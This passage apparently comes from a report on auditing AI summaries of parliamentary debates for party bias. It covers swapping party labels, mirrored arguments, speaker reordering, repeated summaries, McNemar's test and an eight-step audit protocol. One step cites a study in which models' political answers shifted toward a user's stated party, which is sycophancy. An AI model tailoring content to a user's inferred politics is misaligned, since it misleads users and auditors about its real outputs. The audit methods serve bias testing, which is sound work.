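A speaker's party is harder to swap than their gender because party affects what a speech means. Attacking the government's bill is a rebellion only when a government member does it. If the auditor changes only that speaker's party and the summary then covers the speech more or less fully, the difference may reflect good summarising rather than slant. The auditor should instead exchange the parties throughout the transcript, including in phrases such as "the Labour government", so that each speech keeps its role in the debate.

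Some speeches, such as an attack on a particular party's past budget, will still make no sense. The auditor can exclude them, as Rickman did with some care records, but the results then won't cover some of the most partisan speeches.

Audits need to test the effect of names separately from that of party labels. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models prioritise emergency patients, changed only the gender in one test, replaced the name with another from the same gender and racial group in a second, and removed both name and gender in a third. A parliament could likewise run separate tests that change only the party, replace a member's name with a party colleague's, and remove both name and party. If summaries cover a speech equally well with no party and with party A's label, but less well with party B's, the gap is a penalty for B.

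Judges shouldn't see party labels, since Vallejo Vera and Driggers found that party names change how models read a statement. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) had models summarise texts that were identical except for the demographic group of the people described, then masked the demographic words before scoring the summaries.

### Why an unchanged summary doesn't clear the model

If swapping the labels consistently changes which speeches a summary includes, the summariser depends on the labels. If the same speeches are included after the swap, the summariser may still drop certain arguments regardless of who makes them.

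Suppose each side in the rent-cap debate makes ten arguments. Eight of the supporters' arguments are about hardship and two about property rights, while the opponents make two about hardship and eight about property rights. A summariser that ignores party keeps 60% of hardship arguments and 20% of property-rights arguments. It therefore keeps 52% of the supporters' arguments and 28% of the opponents'. Swapping the party names changes neither figure, so the label swap does not detect the gap of 24 percentage points.

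Wording could have the same effect. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research in which models translated European Parliament speeches by the traditional left and right better than speeches by the radical left, the far right and the Greens. The paper compares translation quality with how predictable each party's language is to a model. If a summariser handled unfamiliar wording badly, a label swap would not reveal the problem, because the speeches would keep that wording.

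A mirrored debate tests whether a summariser favours one side's content. The auditor writes pairs of opposing arguments, matched for length, detail and type of evidence, and puts the two arguments in each pair in different versions of the debate. In one version, supporters tell a personal story about a tenant and opponents give a statistic about building. In the other, supporters give a statistic about rents and opponents tell a story about a builder. The auditor also swaps the order of the arguments. If the summariser keeps more of the supporters' arguments across many such pairs, neither form nor order explains the difference.

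That result shows slant only if people agree that the arguments are equally important. Suppose supporters rate the tenant's story 4 out of 5 for importance and the builder's story 2, while opponents give the opposite ratings. Both stories average 3, but neither group thinks they are equally important. The auditor should use pairs that each group rates as about equal, though this may exclude the arguments people care about most.

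Inserting matched statements keeps more of the real debate. In one copy of the transcript, a speaker might say that a study of 40 towns found building fell by a tenth after a rent cap. In another copy, the speaker would say it rose by a tenth. The auditor would generate a new summary of each copy, whereas Karkehabadi and colleagues changed a source but kept its summary fixed. The two statements differ only in direction, but one may be more surprising or less plausible, so people from both sides would also have to judge that.

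### Reordering the speakers

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested how the order of input articles affects summaries of news about abortion. Each of 40 sets had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral article, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash was instructed to represent all sides fairly and summarised every set in all six possible orders.

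An article was more similar to the summary when it came first, whatever its stance on abortion. The difference in BERTScore was 0.02 to 0.04. Two other measures, of shared wording and factual consistency, showed no significant effect. Ma analyzed the summaries as if they were unrelated, although the same articles appeared in all six orders. Comparing each article's scores across positions would have controlled for differences between articles and might have detected smaller effects.

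Reordering the speakers also lets an auditor separate a preference for one side from a preference for early speakers. Suppose an auditor summarises the same hearing once with each side's witnesses first and gets these results.

| | Coverage when first | Coverage when second |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 50% | 40% |
| Opponents | 46% | 36% |

Speaking first adds 10 points, and being a supporter adds 4. If supporters always speak first in real hearings, readers will see a 14-point gap.

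This works best for blocks of witnesses who don't answer one another. The auditor should repeat it whenever the tool's model changes. Li and colleagues found that having models write out more reasoning before answering generally reduces position bias, at least in questions about sets of documents.

### Summarising the same debate many times

A single summary can't show whether the model usually leaves out an argument or did so by chance. If an argument appears in 14 of 20 summaries of the same transcript, its estimated chance of inclusion is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Averaging these chances over each side's arguments gives a steadier measure of that side's coverage. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) repeats summaries under identical settings to measure how much a model's output varies.

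*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) applied a similar method to 13 models, using medical abstracts, sections of scientific papers and 90 meeting transcripts. The models wrote summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, five times at each length. Software then checked which facts remained as the summaries got shorter. An auditor could use the same procedure to see whether one side's arguments disappear sooner than the other's.

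Repeated summaries by the same model were quite consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.75 to 0.80. But when the researchers asked models to rate the importance of different topics, the ratings correlated only weakly with what their summaries included (0.33 on average). Asking a model whether its summary is balanced is therefore a poor substitute for testing it.

Repeated runs show what a model tends to omit, but not whether the omissions are justified. A model might drop one side's arguments sooner because they were weaker.

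### Comparing models and people

Agreement between models is weak evidence of fairness, because the models may tend to leave out the same things. In the salience study, models from different companies often agreed about as closely as models from the same family, but the facts they included only weakly matched people's ratings of importance. Disagreement is more useful to an auditor because it shows which arguments people should check.

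Human-written digests don't provide a correct answer either. The experts who rated topics from meetings had an average correlation of only 0.60. *Beyond Transcripts* (2026) found that the best models' summaries of conversations were more informative than people's first drafts or drafts edited once, but not significantly more informative than drafts that other people had edited several times. A digest written in a hurry by a single official may therefore omit more than the AI summary does.

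Models' summaries also follow the order of the source more closely than people's do, according to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026). An auditor therefore shouldn't treat every difference in order as a sign of slant.

Comparing the gap between the parties in officials' digests and in AI summaries is more informative. Suppose the digests convey 45% of the government's arguments and 40% of the opposition's, while AI summaries of the same meetings convey 50% and 35%. Switching to AI would widen the gap from 5 percentage points to 15. A parliament can use that result without deciding what a perfect digest would contain.

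Digests written by partisans could set limits on acceptable slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores a model's response by placing it between a left-slanted text and a right-slanted one. For a debate, each party's staff could write the digest most favourable to their own side that they still consider accurate. The AI summaries would be hard to defend if they regularly conveyed less of the opposition's case than the government staff's digests did.

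### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor takes a set of debates containing 200 speeches, half from party A and half from party B. The auditor summarises each debate twice, once with the real party labels and once with the labels swapped, so each speech appears once under each label.

| | Included under label B | Left out under label B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included under label A | 90 | 40 | 130 |
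| Left out under label A | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Total | 118 | 82 | 200 |

The summaries include 65% of speeches under label A and 59% under label B, a gap of 6 percentage points. *McNemar's test* checks whether such a gap could easily be chance, using only the speeches whose treatment changed. If b speeches appear only under label A and c only under label B, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 28)² / (40 + 28) = 2.1

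This gap is not significant (p is about 0.15), because significance at the usual 5% level requires a value of at least 3.84. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 14 points, so the audit hasn't shown that labels matter, but it hasn't ruled out a large effect.

With 1,000 speeches and the same rates, 200 appear only under label A and 140 only under label B. The statistic is 10.6 (p about 0.001), and the interval narrows to between 2.4 and 9.6 points.

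Some of the 68 speeches whose treatment changed would also change if the auditor ran the same transcript twice, so not all of them are evidence of a label effect. A balanced total can also hide an effect, because the differences may cancel out if A's speeches do better under label A and B's do better under label B. The auditor should therefore report the results separately for each party's own speeches.

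Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning the size of such a test. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ at the 5% level, the number of speeches is about

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference between a speech's two results. Here V is about 0.34, so detecting a 6-point gap takes roughly 730 speeches, and detecting a 3-point gap takes almost 3,000.

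Summarising each speech several times can reduce the number of speeches an audit needs. If all the variance came from randomness between runs, five summaries under each label would cut the number from 730 to about 150. If half came from real differences between speeches in how the label affects their summaries, the auditor would still need about 440. Miller advises against reducing randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its output is, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

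### Speeches in the same debate

McNemar's test assumes that the speeches are independent, but including one speech in a summary leaves less room for others from the same debate. Suppose the first summary includes Allen of party A and leaves out Brown of party B, and the summary with exchanged labels does the opposite by chance. Allen and Brown each appear only when labelled A, since Brown carried that label the second time, so a single chance substitution adds two speeches to A's count.

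Miller's remedy is a *clustered standard error*. Score each speech 1 if it appears only under label A, −1 if it appears only under label B and 0 otherwise. Subtract the average score from each, then add up the results within each debate. If D is the total for a debate and n is the number of speeches, the standard error is

SE = √(sum of D² over all debates) / n

On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. If clustering only doubled the standard error in the audit of 1,000 speeches, the test statistic would fall from 10.6 to 2.6, which is not significant (p about 0.10). Adding debates reduces the standard error more than adding speeches from the same debates.

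Summary length can also distort the result when the parties are unequal in size. Suppose A made 150 of the 200 speeches and the summaries with the real labels happen to be longer. Most of the extra space will go to A's members, who carry label A in those summaries, and this will look like a preference for that label. The auditor should set the same word limit for every summary and report the actual lengths.

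An auditor who tries several baselines and reports the largest gap will often report a gap that arose by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem when researchers compare four models in all six pairs. With a 5% false-positive rate for each test, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 26%. Choosing the baseline in advance prevents this and stops either party from picking the one that suits it after seeing the results.

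### A protocol for a parliament

The UK Parliament's information and digital strategy for 2026–30 emphasises effective evaluation of emerging technologies, according to Davies (2026). A parliament could audit a summarising tool as follows.

1. **Agree the rules.** Before anyone sees a result, representatives of the parties choose the baseline, define what counts as conveying an argument and set the largest acceptable gap. To rule out a label gap of more than 3 points either way, the audit in the example would need at least 1,450 speeches even if the true gap were zero, and more after allowing for clustering.
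2. **Choose the debates.** Staff draw recent debates at random from a range of topics, including some from before and after a change of government if possible.
3. **Test the tool as people use it.** They keep its usual model, prompt and settings. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of survey questions. That fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. If the tool tells the model who the user is, the audit should vary that too.
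4. **Prepare the transcripts.** Staff make copies with the parties exchanged, with party labels removed and, where the debate allows it, with the speakers reordered. People from each party reject copies that no longer make sense. A smaller set of mirrored debates tests for a preference between arguments.
5. **Include checks with known answers.** *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where there should be no difference, and includes cases with a known difference. A parliament can compare two sets of summaries of unchanged transcripts, then add a set from a model instructed to favour one party. The audit should find a gap only in the second comparison.
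6. **Score the summaries.** Staff summarise every version several times, mask the names and parties, and use a judge that has passed a test with planted deletions for both sides. A panel with equal numbers from each party checks a sample.
7. **Report the gaps separately.** The report gives each party's coverage in the original debates, the effects of labels and order, the results by topic, the summary lengths and any refusals, with standard errors clustered by debate.
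8. **Repeat the audit.** Staff run it again whenever the supplier changes the model or the parliament changes the prompt.
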